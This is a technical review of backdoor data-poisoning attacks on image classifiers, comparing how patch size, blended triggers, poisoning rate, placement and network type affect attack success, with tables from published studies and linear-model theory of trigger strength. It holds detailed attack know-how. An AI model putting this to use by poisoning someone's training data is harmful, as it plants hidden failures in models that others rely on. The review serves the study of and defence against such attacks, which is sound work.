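In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer to tell two ImageNet classes apart, such as coffeepots and Scottish deerhounds. Each trigger is a square of blurred random colours, which the attacker pastes at random positions in the test images. The attacker wants images of the source class (coffeepots) that carry the trigger to be labelled as the target class (deerhounds). The victim trains on 800 clean images of each class plus the images the attacker has altered.

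In a clean-label poisoning attack on AlexNet, the attacker makes small changes to pictures of the target class. The changed pictures still look normal and have the correct label, but the network's frozen layers turn them into features that resemble those of source images stamped with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training set.

The standard setting is a 30-pixel patch and 100 altered images. Saha and colleagues changed one of the two at a time and averaged over ten pairs of classes. They also ran ordinary dirty-label poisoning with the same numbers of images:

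| Patch width | Altered images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on stamped images | Accuracy on stamped images, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels | 100 | 98.0% | 63.0% | – |
| 30 pixels | 100 | 98.2% | 43.7% | 42.4% |
| 60 pixels | 100 | 98.9% | 11.8% | – |
| 30 pixels | 50 | 98.8% | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| 30 pixels | 200 | 97.6% | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 30 pixels | 400 | 96.1% | 21.4% | 22.3% |

With only two classes, every wrong answer on a stamped source image is the target label. Attack success is therefore 100% minus the accuracy on stamped images, which gives 37%, 56% and 88% for the three patch sizes.

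Shrinking the patch from the standard 1.8% of the image to 0.4% lowered attack success by 19 points, about as much as halving the number of altered images (17 points). Enlarging the patch to 7.2% raised success by 32 points, while using four times as many altered images raised it by 22. Patch area and the number of altered images can therefore substitute for each other, but not at a constant rate.

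Raising the number of altered images from 50 to 400 lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points, whereas the largest of the three patches gave the highest clean accuracy. One possible reason is that a large patch moves the features of stamped images further from those of clean source images, so the last layer can separate them with fewer mistakes. Four hundred altered images would also make up a third of the target class's training data, which is more than most attackers could supply.

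Dirty-label poisoning was five points better with 50 images and about equal with 400. Results varied by roughly 15 points between pairs of classes, so these differences are too small to matter. It makes sense that hiding the trigger made so little difference, because the last layer receives only features, and the attacker has made the features of the two kinds of altered image nearly the same.

Saha and colleagues' attack worked on an AlexNet with frozen layers, whereas Abad and colleagues' attack failed almost completely when they trained only the network's last layer. The results probably differ because Saha and colleagues used larger patches, far fewer classes and a much higher poisoning rate.

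This trade-off also appears with other triggers. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack in which the attacker can make the trigger stronger in testing ($s'$) than in training ($s$). With 20 altered CIFAR-10 images and a very faint training trigger, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time when the test trigger was equally faint and 95.9% when it was 2.5 times as strong. On the larger dataset IN-100, weakening the training trigger by a third lowered success from 89.0% to 50.3% with the same number of altered images.

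Enlarging the patch improves the attack only up to a point. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested square patches up to 96 pixels wide on networks that learn to drive by imitation. The attack stopped improving at about 5×5 pixels, whether the attacker altered 5% or 20% of the frames in which the driver accelerated. These networks choose actions rather than classify images, so this threshold probably doesn't carry over to ImageNet.

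### How much of the effect comes from covering the object

A 60-pixel patch at a random position can hide much of the coffeepot. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the attack easier with large patches.

An unpoisoned network correctly classified 98.7% of images stamped with the 30-pixel patch, so at this size the patch alone explains at most 1.3 of the 56 percentage points of attack success. The paper has no such control for the 60-pixel patch, so the 88% attack success at that size could include more errors that the patch causes by itself.

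The missing control probably wouldn't change the result much. The untouched network scored 99.3% on clean images of both classes, so the 30-pixel patch seems to lower its accuracy by less than one percentage point. If a patch with four times the area lowered accuracy ten times as much, the untouched network would still be right more than 90% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the trojaned one.

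But covering the object can also help the attacker in a way that an untouched network wouldn't reveal. The trojan pushes the prediction towards "deerhound", while the visible parts of the coffeepot push it away. If the patch hides some of the coffeepot, a weaker push from the trojan is enough. The extra success then depends on the trojan, even if the network recognises the larger trigger no better than the smaller one. To measure this effect, an experimenter could paste a 60-pixel square with an unrelated pattern next to a small trigger and see whether success rises. Saha and colleagues did not run this test, so the gain from 56% to 88% can't be attributed entirely to a more recognisable trigger.

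### The number of classes changes the success rate

Saha and colleagues also attacked networks with more classes. With 400 altered images, the results were:

| Classes the network can choose from | Images the attacker stamps | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | one source class | 78.6% |
| 20 | one source class | 69.3% |
| 20 | any class except the target | 30.7% |
| 1,000 | one source class | 36.0% |

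On the 1,000-class network, success rose from 49.2% with 600 altered images to 59.2% with 800 and 63.4% with 1,000. These rates are far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but lower than the two-class rates for the same number of images.

Part of the drop comes from how success is counted. On ImageNet, the attack counts as a failure if the network labels a stamped coffeepot "teapot" instead of the target class. A two-class network can't make this error because its only wrong label is the target. The target label also has to outscore 999 others on ImageNet instead of one. The poisoning rate is much lower too, because 400 images are a fifth of the two-class training set but a tiny fraction of ImageNet.

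In the 20-class task, success fell from 69.3% to 30.7% when the stamped images could come from any of 19 source classes instead of one. The altered images have to resemble stamped images in the network's features, and stamped images from 19 classes vary much more than those from one. Lin and colleagues' success rates of 98–100% were for stamped images from any class, so even Saha and colleagues' 1,000-class result is for an easier task.

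### Networks that train from scratch

Saha and colleagues' attack relies on the victim keeping the features that the attacker used to prepare the images. When they prepared the images with an earlier layer and the victim retrained only the last layer, accuracy on stamped images was 50.4%. When the victim retrained all three fully connected layers, accuracy rose to 64.6%, so the attack was weaker.

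Changing the network weakens the attack of Saha and colleagues further. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated it and other published attacks under common conditions, averaging each result over 100 trials. On CIFAR-10, the Saha attack succeeded 69% of the time against a variant of AlexNet, but as little as 18% against ResNet-18.

The attack fails almost completely on a network trained from scratch, which develops its own features. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) measured an average success rate of 4.1% for it across three types of network on CIFAR-10. The paper's own clean-label attack reached 80.5% with the same share of altered images. This second attack alters images so that training on them changes the network in much the same way as training it to give stamped source images the target label. The attacker computes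 the alterations on a separate network and needs no access to the victim's.

They then attacked networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. With a 30-pixel patch and about 500 altered images, or 0.05% of the training set, success was 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNet-V2. On ResNet-18 they also varied the size of the patch and the number of images:

| Patch width | Area share | Altered images | Attack success |
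|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 500 | 38.0% |
| 30 pixels | 1.8% | 500 | 44.0% |
| 45 pixels | 4.0% | 500 | 50.5% |
| 30 pixels | 1.8% | 250 | 27.3% |

Attack success rises with patch size here as well, though more slowly than in the two-class task. With 1,000 classes, mistakes caused by covering the object can hardly explain the rise, so it is better evidence that size itself helps. The trend is uncertain, however, because Souri and colleagues give an error margin of 6.7 points for the 44%, and success differs by only 12.5 points between the smallest and largest patches.

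Halving the number of images lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points, about as much as in the AlexNet experiment. Success also depends on how much the attacker may change each training image. When Souri and colleagues raised this limit by 50%, the 25-pixel patch succeeded 52% of the time, slightly more often than the 45-pixel patch under the original limit.

Clean accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8% on ResNet-18 and from 71.9% to 68.6% on MobileNet-V2. The poisoning is unlikely to explain a drop of two or three points across 1,000 classes, because it slightly altered only 500 photographs and left their labels correct. Souri and colleagues started their attack from ready-made networks, and the clean figures probably describe those, while the trojaned networks went through the researchers' own training. If so, most of the difference comes from the training procedure. As with Lin and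 colleagues' AlexNets, a clean network trained the same way would show whether this is right.

On CIFAR-10, a basic version of the attack succeeded 34.0% of the time with the patch at random positions and 19.3% with the patch always in the bottom right corner. Fixed placement usually works better, possibly because the training images show the patch in the same place every time, but the training images in this attack don't show the patch at all. Preparing them for many positions may instead make the altered images more varied and thus more likely to affect what the network learns. The patch's pattern had little effect, as the full attack succeeded 82.1% of the time with a new random pattern in each of 24 runs and 85.3% with the standard patch, both with a margin of almost six points.

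### Patches and blended triggers for all 1,000 classes

Schneider and colleagues' dirty-label attack on all 1,000 ImageNet classes also needs only altered training data. Besides the black and white patch in the corner, Schneider and colleagues tested a blended trigger, which divides the whole picture into 30 rectangles and tints each with one of two colours at 20% opacity. For both kinds they compared related patterns, in which similar classes have similar triggers, with a baseline of unrelated random patterns:

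| Altered images | Share of training set | Patch, related | Patch, baseline | Blended, related | Blended, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

The patch did better than the blended trigger at every number of altered images. The related blended trigger with 5,000 altered images still did worse than the related patch with 2,000, so an attacker using the blended trigger needs more than 2.5 times as many images to match that result.

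The blended trigger is weaker than the patch even though both change the picture by about the same amount. In the stamping formula, a trigger changes each pixel by $M(\Delta - x)$. The patch has $M = 1$ on 3.8% of the image, and the blended trigger has $M = 0.2$ everywhere. The average of $M^2$ over the image is 0.038 for the patch and 0.04 for the blended trigger, so the mean squared change is about the same if their colours contrast equally with the photograph. A change seems easier to learn when it is concentrated in a small opaque area than when it is spread thinly. Faint tints also resemble ordinary differences in lighting, which a network has to ignore to classify photographs well.

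The related patch stopped improving at about 96%, while the baseline patch reached 100%. Schneider and colleagues explain that 30 black or white squares are too few to give every class a clearly different pattern when similar classes must have similar patterns. More squares would fix this but would require more altered images. Related patterns therefore work better than unrelated ones only when the attacker can alter few images.

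Schneider and colleagues measured how much related patterns help across classes by altering one image for each of 100 classes and varying the number altered for the other 900. As that number increased, attack success on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%. The baseline showed no such effect.

The number of images per class matters more for the baseline than the overall poisoning rate does. With 12,000 altered images, Schneider and colleagues attacked larger versions of ImageNet using a ResNet-101:

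| Dataset | Altered images per class | Share of training set | Patch, related | Patch, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 classes | 6 | 0.40% | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 classes | 3 | 0.22% | 91.8% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 classes | 2 | 0.15% | 47.3% | 0.02% |

At a poisoning rate of about 0.4%, the baseline patch succeeded nearly every time with 2,000 classes but only 2.1% of the time with 1,000. The networks differ, but the comparison supports a warning by Schwarzschild and colleagues that success rates can vary greatly with dataset size even when the percentage of altered images is the same. Readers therefore learn little from a poisoning rate unless they also know the size of the dataset and the number of target labels.

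The twelve ResNet-18s with trojans for 1,000 classes had accuracies between 68.5% and 69.8% on clean images, compared with 68.5% for one without trojans. The small gains are probably due to chance differences between training runs, which suggests that such differences can exceed one point even on the full validation set.

Lin and colleagues claim that *IU*, a successor to this attack with a faint trigger, achieves a success rate of up to 91.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.16%. However, their detailed results show success rates of 72.0% on ResNet-18 and 79.4% on ResNet-50 at that poisoning rate, and 91.3% only at 0.62%.

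### A clustering study in which 50 pixels did more damage than 60

Larger patches always worked better in the classifier experiments above, but clustering, in which a network sorts pictures into groups without labels, gave a different result. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) attacked a method that makes two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each picture and trains the network to treat them as the same. A patch that survives in both versions makes them easy to match, so the network learns to rely on the patch.

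They used 13,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and stamped 10% of them at random positions, with a different pattern for each class. In testing, they stamped each picture with the pattern of a different class. There is no target label, so they measured damage instead of attack success. Accuracy here is the share of pictures that end up in the right group once each group has been matched to a class:

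| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on stamped images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 89.5% | 89.0% | 0.5 points |
| Trained with 40-pixel patches | 88.6% | 82.9% | 5.7 points |
| Trained with 50-pixel patches | 88.4% | 73.3% | 15.1 points |
| Trained with 60-pixel patches | 91.5% | 79.4% | 12.1 points |

The unpoisoned network lost only half a point of accuracy on stamped images, so covering part of the picture did little harm by itself. These patches were apparently 50 pixels wide. This makes it slightly less likely that the 60-pixel result on AlexNet is explained by the patch covering the object, although the tasks are different.

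Zhou and colleagues attribute the peak at 50 pixels to two opposing effects. Cropping, resizing and recolouring can weaken a small patch, while a very large patch interferes with the content of the picture instead of serving as a compact shortcut. The explanation for small patches is plausible, since a random crop is more likely to leave a recognisable part of a large patch than of a small one.

The explanation for large patches is less convincing. Hiding more of the picture during testing should make the grouping worse, so any benefit would have to come from training. A large patch might hide so much of a training picture that the network no longer connects the pattern with that picture's class, but if large patches interfered with learning in this way, clean accuracy should fall, and it was highest with the 60-pixel patches. Zhou and colleagues did not test either part of the explanation,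 for example by switching off the random crops.

The peak may not be real, since the study gives only one result per size and no error margins. In a separate test at a fixed patch size, changing the random pattern moved accuracy on stamped images from 73.2% to 83.1%, more than the six-point gap between the 50-pixel and 60-pixel patches. That gap shrinks to three points when measured against each network's own clean accuracy. But it remains large on normalised mutual information, another measure of how well the groups match the classes, which fell by 30.2 points with 50-pixel patches and 15.2 with 60-pixel ones.

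The 50-pixel result may also reflect a selection effect. It is identical to the result in the study's main experiment, and Zhou and colleagues say they adjusted the shape, size and position of their triggers to suit clustering. If they chose 50 pixels because it had worked well in a trial run, it would tend to look better than neighbouring sizes even if size made no real difference.

A flat effect would fit better with an earlier study, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021). It used a related kind of training, in which a ResNet-50 learned to match three million pictures with their captions. An attack with 300 altered pictures and a patch in the top left corner succeeded about half the time. In tests with eight networks per patch size, the attack grew stronger up to a patch width of 16 pixels and then levelled off, with at most a slight decline at 32.

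## What theory predicts about stronger triggers

Most of the experiments so far found that larger patches work better, but the clustering study found a peak at 50 pixels. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues) proves that such peaks can occur in simple classifiers. In the paper's model, attack success rises and then falls as the attacker makes the training trigger stronger. The result assumes that the test trigger stays the same, but in most patch experiments it changes.

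### A linear classifier with two classes

In the model, an image is a list $x$ of $p$ numbers with a label $y$ of +1 or −1. Images are normally distributed around a mean $\mu$ in class +1 and around $-\mu$ in class −1. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much images vary around their class mean in each direction, where a direction is any pattern of changes to the pixels, such as brightening the top left corner.

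The attacker relabels some images of class −1, a share $\phi$ of the training set, as +1. Each of these images $x$ becomes $x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength.

The classifier has a weight vector $\theta$, with one weight per pixel value. It computes the score $\theta^\top x$ and predicts +1 if the score is positive. Training minimises the average loss plus a regularisation penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, which keeps the weights small.

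Two averages describe the result. The clean alignment $h_\mu$ is the average of $\mu^\top\theta$ and shows how well the classifier has learned the real difference between the classes. The trigger alignment $h_v$ is the average of $v^\top\theta$ and shows how strongly it responds to the trigger. A clean image of class −1 has a mean score of $-h_\mu$, and a test trigger of strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ adds $\alpha_{\text{test}}h_v$. The attack success rate is therefore

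$$\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h_v - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Flynn and colleagues keep $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ fixed because practical limits, such as the size of a sticker on a stop sign, apply to the test trigger but not to the training trigger.

### How training strength affects accuracy and success

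Clean accuracy rises with the trigger strength $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$, the altered images are ordinary images with wrong labels, so they conflict with the clean ones. A stronger trigger moves them away from the clean images, so the classifier can fit them with less damage to its other predictions. Clean accuracy then approaches that of a classifier trained without the altered images, but doesn't exceed it.

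The rise also depends on limited training data. When there are few images, the weights contain random errors that add noise to every score, and a higher $h_\mu$ makes the useful part of the score larger relative to this noise. With unlimited data the noise disappears, and strong triggers no longer have this advantage over very weak ones. For a linear classifier trained on 9,600 CIFAR-10 images, Flynn and colleagues calculate that the noise makes up about a fifth of the scores' variance.

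This could explain why the smallest squares, which are the weakest triggers, reduced clean accuracy most on two of the three ImageNet networks.

As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success with a fixed test trigger rises to a peak and then falls. When the training trigger's strength $\alpha$ is large, even a small weight along $v$ gives the stamped training images a high score, so training does little to increase that weight further. The weight is then too small for a weaker test trigger to work. Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak exists for a range of loss functions, including the logistic loss, a standard choice for two-class problems.

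Triggers work best along directions in which clean images vary little. These directions are otherwise of little use for classification, so putting weight on them barely changes the classifier's scores on clean images.

Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on ResNet-18 networks that distinguished airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. The trigger brightened a 2×2 block in the top left corner by adding to the pixels instead of replacing them. The test strength was 0.5, which brightened each colour value in the block by about 37 on the 0–255 scale, and the training strength ranged from zero to three times the test strength. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with training strength, while attack success peaked and then declined. They also tried 20 other directions at a strength of 0.5 in both training and testing, and low-variance directions worked best. The effects are therefore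 not limited to linear classifiers, although a four-pixel trigger and two classes of small images make a much simpler test than ImageNet would.

### A worked example

For the squared loss, $\frac{1}{2}(1 - y\,\theta^\top x)^2$, the trigger alignment has a simple formula if $v$ is unrelated to the difference between the classes:

$$h_v = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

with

$$A = \tau\phi g_{vv}\big(1 + 2\tau(1-\phi)g_{\mu\mu}\big),\qquad B = 1 + \tau g_{\mu\mu},\qquad C = \tau\phi g_{vv}\big(1 + \tau(1-\phi)g_{\mu\mu}\big)$$

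The number $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when there are far more training images than pixel values. The quantity $g_{\mu\mu} = \mu^\top(\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}\mu$ is large if the classes are far apart relative to their scatter, and $g_{vv} = v^\top(\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}v$ is large if clean images vary little along $v$.

The alignment grows in proportion to $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small, peaks at $\alpha^2 = B/C$, and shrinks roughly as $1/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is large, because the squared term in the denominator then dominates.

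If $\tau = g_{\mu\mu} = g_{vv} = 1$ and $\phi = 0.05$, then $A = 0.145$, $B = 2$ and $C = 0.0975$, so the peak is at $\alpha = \sqrt{20.5}$, or about 4.5. If the variance along $v$ is four times as large and regularisation is negligible, $g_{vv}$ falls to 0.25. The peak then moves to $\alpha \approx 9.1$ and is half as high.

### When the training and test triggers match

Most patch experiments use the same patch in training and testing, so $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ rises together with $\alpha$. Flynn and colleagues don't give a formula for this case, but it follows from theirs. The clean alignment is

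$$h_\mu = \frac{A_0 + A_2\alpha^2}{B + C\alpha^2},\qquad A_0 = \tau(1-2\phi)g_{\mu\mu},\qquad A_2 = \tau^2\phi(1-\phi)g_{\mu\mu}g_{vv}$$

Setting $\alpha_{\text{test}} = \alpha$ gives a mean score of $\alpha h_v - h_\mu$ for a stamped image. The numerator contains $(A - A_2)\alpha^2$, and $A - A_2$ is exactly $C$, so

$$\text{mean score} = \frac{C\alpha^2 - A_0}{B + C\alpha^2}$$

This rises steadily with $\alpha$ and approaches 1, so it has no peak. It crosses zero at $\alpha^2 = A_0/C$, where the attack succeeds half the time. In the example, $A_0$ is 0.9 and the crossing is at about 3.0.

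The table compares matched triggers with a test trigger fixed at strength 4. Its success rates are calculated from the scores, assuming that clean images have variance 1 in every direction, regularisation is negligible and training data is plentiful. Under these assumptions, an untouched classifier would be 84% accurate.

| Training strength | Mean score, test strength fixed at 4 | Attack success, test strength fixed at 4 | Mean score, matched | Attack success, matched |
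|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.18 | 35% | −0.38 | 20% |
| 2 | +0.03 | 52% | −0.21 | 33% |
| 3 | +0.14 | 62% | −0.01 | 49% |
| 4 | +0.19 | 65% | +0.19 | 65% |
| 6 | +0.16 | 62% | +0.47 | 83% |
| 12 | −0.05 | 46% | +0.82 | 95% |

With a fixed test trigger, raising the training strength from 4 to 12 lowers success from 65% to 46%. When the test trigger matches the training trigger, the same change raises success to 95%, close to a limit of 98%. Success with matched triggers therefore rises sharply past a threshold and then levels off, which is roughly the pattern in the patch experiments. On small images, success jumped when the patch grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width, and on ImageNet even the smallest corner square had a success rate close to 100%.

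The theory therefore gives little support to the peak in the clustering study, which apparently used the same patch size in training and testing. Random crops rescaled the training patches, so the sizes didn't match exactly, but the theory doesn't cover crops.

### From trigger strength to patch size

The strength $\alpha$ is the length of the change to the image, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Suppose a patch $w$ pixels wide changes each colour value under it by a typical amount $c$. It changes $3w^2$ values, so

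$$\alpha = c\,w\sqrt{3}$$

At constant contrast, strength therefore grows with the patch's width, and $\alpha^2$ grows with its area. Widening a square patch from 20 to 60 pixels triples the strength. If the contrast is zero, as with a black patch on the black corner of a handwritten-digit image, the strength is zero at any size.

Enlarging a patch also changes the direction $v$, which can cancel part of the gain. Suppose the patch has one flat colour. If the pixels of clean photographs varied independently, the variance along $v$ would be the same for all patch sizes, and doubling the width would make the trigger twice as strong relative to natural variation. If all the pixels in the patch's area always became brighter or darker together, doubling the width would also double the natural variation along $v$, and the larger patch would gain nothing. Photographs lie somewhere in between. (A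 pasted square also has sharp edges, which few photographs have in exactly that place, so its real advantage is probably larger than this comparison suggests.)

By the same reasoning, textured patches should be stronger triggers than flat-coloured ones. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel lies in a direction where the data vary little. The ImageNet results match this prediction when the patch is placed at random, but not when it is in the corner.

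However, making a trigger larger is not fully equivalent to making it stronger. In the linear model, a stronger test trigger always helps the attack once the classifier has learned to respond to the trigger. But when Liu, Qiao and colleagues trained an object detector on a 50-pixel trigger, the detector responded less often to a 100-pixel version, probably because enlarging a patch also changes its pattern.

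### Networks that learn their own features

A linear classifier can only adjust the weights of fixed inputs, much as a network with frozen filters can only adjust its last layers. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compare such a classifier with one that can also learn a new feature. They use the same trigger in training and testing, and their second classifier is

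$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The squared term is a detector that responds to large values along the direction $u$. Its coefficient $\beta$ is provably zero without stamped images, so the attack creates the detector.

This changes how strong a trigger the attacker needs for a given number of stamped images. Let $\pi$ be the stamped share of the class that the attacker alters. In the linear classifier, the trigger's effect grows as $\pi\alpha^2$, as in the earlier calculation for a network that trains only its last layer. In the classifier that learns features, $\beta$ grows as $\pi\alpha^2$ and the test trigger contributes another $\alpha^2$, so the effect grows as $\pi\alpha^4$. When $\pi$ is small, the strength needed for a given success rate is therefore proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$ without feature learning and to $\pi^{-1/4}$ with it. An attacker with a hundredth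 of the stamped images needs a trigger 10 times as strong without feature learning, but only about 3.2 times as strong with it. At constant contrast, the patch needs 100 times the area in the first case and 10 times in the second.

For small $\pi$, the success rates are

$$\Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{e}{e+2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\varrho}{\varrho+4}\right)$$

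with $e = \pi\alpha^2T^2$ for the linear classifier and $\varrho = \pi\alpha^4T^4$ for the one that learns a feature. Here $S$ measures how far apart the classes are and $T$ converts the trigger's strength into units of natural variation. With $S = 1.5$, $T = 1$ and 1% of the class stamped, reaching 60% success takes a strength of about 13.5 without feature learning and 4.4 with it. Both classifiers approach the same maximum, $\Phi\big(\frac{1+S^2}{S}\big)$, which is 98.5% for $S = 1.5$. Some images are such clear examples of their own class that even a very strong trigger doesn't change the prediction.

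On CIFAR-10, success on ResNet-152 rose from 40% with a 6% patch to over 90% with an 8% patch. The 8% patch is a third wider, so it is a third stronger at constant contrast. Starting from 40% with $S = 1.5$, the formulas predict that success rises to 60% without feature learning and 78% with it. With classes twice as far apart, the predictions are 74% and 93%. The measured jump is therefore plausible if the classes are well separated and the network can adapt its features to some extent. Abad and colleagues froze the filters but not the batch-normalisation layers, which may have allowed some adaptation.

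Feature learning could also explain why they found size more important than the poisoning rate. In the linear theory, only the product of area and rate matters, so quadrupling either should have the same effect. With feature learning, success depends on the rate times the square of the area, so size matters more. The clean-label attack of Souri and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation. Their networks trained from scratch, yet doubling the number of poisoned images helped more than making the patch 1.8 times as wide. This may be because the trigger never appeared in those training images.

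Seddik and Seddik also report that clean accuracy doesn't change to first order in $\pi$. This is compatible with the rise Flynn and colleagues found, because that rise depends on noise from limited training data, and Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data.

The experimental support is weaker than it looks, because one test mainly checks the mathematics. Seddik and Seddik drew its training points from normal distributions fitted to CIFAR-10 photographs of ships and birds. With $\pi$ at 1% and a trigger strength of 3, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 28% without it. They also trained ordinary neural networks with and without feature learning, and at every poisoning rate a weaker trigger was enough to attack those that learned features.

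In describing the best direction, they mistakenly write that $T$ is large along directions in which the data already vary. Their formula, $T = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, is largest where the data vary least, which agrees with Flynn and colleagues. Their image experiments used the direction of greatest variance, which is the hardest for the attacker according to the formula.

### Distance from the clean images

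Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, reach similar conclusions without assuming a linear classifier. They derive upper and lower bounds on a trojaned model's error on clean and stamped images. The upper bounds include the ordinary error of learning from limited data and a term for how often clean images lie far out along the trigger's direction. This term shrinks as the trigger gets stronger, because the stamped images move to a region with few clean ones and the two groups interfere less.

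In this theory, even an extremely weak trigger succeeds, given enough data, if clean images don't vary at all in the trigger's direction, as with the corner pixels that are dark in every handwritten digit. If the images vary in every direction with a normal distribution, the required strength grows as $\sqrt{\ln n}$ with the number of training images $n$. At a fixed poisoning rate, going from 10,000 images to ImageNet's 1.28 million raises the required strength by only about a quarter.

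Wang and colleagues strengthened a square patch trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 images by doubling its pixel value from 15 to 30. Attack success rose from 87% to 99%, and clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93%.

If the trigger is strong enough, altering a single training image can be enough to plant a backdoor. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear models and fully connected networks in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. For linear classifiers, the trigger strength that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the number of training images, although much weaker triggers worked in their experiments.

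Pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how strong a patch can be. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a 20-pixel square can change 1,200 of them by at most 1 each, so its strength can't exceed about 35. The limit for a 60-pixel square is about 104. An attacker who already uses the highest possible contrast can only increase the strength further by enlarging the patch.

### Placement, hidden content and more classes

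The linear model greatly exaggerates the importance of location. It gives every pixel its own weight, so a patch moved to a place that doesn't overlap the old one is a completely different trigger. If the attacker spreads the stamped images evenly over $K$ such places, then under the worked example's assumptions, the equations of Flynn and colleagues give the same scores as for a single fixed trigger of strength $\alpha/\sqrt{K}$. This result is also derived from their equations and doesn't appear in their paper. A 224×224 image has 121 separate places for a 20-pixel square, so a randomly placed trigger would have to be 11 times as strong as a fixed one to get the same scores.

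For ImageNet networks, doubling the square trigger's width from 20 to 40 pixels was enough to make random placement almost as successful as corner placement. Convolutional networks partly transfer what they learn about a patch in one position to other positions.

The model also adds the trigger to the image instead of pasting it over the pixels, so the formulas leave out the effect of covering the object. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (2023) does include that effect. It studies trojans in small synthetic datasets that stand in for larger ones, and it bounds the gap between the attack's performance in training and in testing. One term of the bound falls to zero as the trigger grows to cover the whole image, because all stamped images are then identical. A falling upper bound is consistent with higher success for larger triggers but doesn't prove it.

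The formulas also describe only average results for two classes, not a single training run or a network with 1,000 classes. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu study a convolutional network with only two layers. According to Peinemann and colleagues, Li and Liu's analysis also assumes pictures made of random patches, so it is still far from VGG-16 or ResNet-50.

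### Spare capacity and regularisation

A network must have room to learn the trojan as well as its ordinary task. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define memorisation capacity as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a type of model can memorise while still classifying ordinary data correctly. They prove that a trojan is possible if and only if this capacity is above zero for stamped images. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ different triggers at once.

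The theorem gives limited support to the claim that VGG networks are easy to trojan because they are large. It shows whether a trojan can exist, but not how easy it is to find by training. AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all have millions of parameters and can contain at least one trojan, so the theorem doesn't rank them by how easy they are to trojan.

In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) measured how easily models learn a trojan by gradually raising the weight of the stamped images in the training loss and recording how quickly the loss on stamped test images fell. Doubling the patch's width, from 3 to 6 pixels on MNIST and from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10, made simple classifiers learn the trojan faster. The effect was greatest in models with weak regularisation, which can fit more complex patterns.

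They also compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes, with a trigger that covers the whole picture:

| Images stamped | Passes through the data | ResNet-18: attack success | ResNet-50: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

The larger network, ResNet-50, learned the trojan better in every setting, and the difference was greatest with few stamped images. It was also one or two points more accurate on clean images, so it may be better at learning in general. Comparing two networks from the same family is cleaner than comparing VGG with ResNet, but depth and size still change together.

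Strong regularisation often blocked the trojan in the simple classifiers while leaving clean accuracy high. The formulas of Flynn and colleagues suggest that this is because the penalty $\lambda$ is added to the variance along $v$ in $g_{vv}$, so it has the most effect where that variance is small. With $\tau = 1$, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 divides $g_{vv}$ by 11 if the variance is 0.1, but only by 1.5 if the variance is 2. Regularisation therefore weakens the low-variance directions that suit triggers best, and reduces clean accuracy only a little as long as the real differences between the classes lie mostly in high-variance directions.

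Dropout is another form of regularisation, so these results make it somewhat more plausible that dropout protects AlexNet, as Abad and colleagues suspect.

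## What inspection of trained trojaned networks shows

An attack success rate measures how often a patch works, but not which part of the patch the network responds to or what else would have the same effect. Researchers have studied both questions by examining trained networks. Lin and colleagues trained their 36 ImageNet networks so that they could test saliency maps, which show the input pixels that an explanation method identifies as responsible for a network's output.

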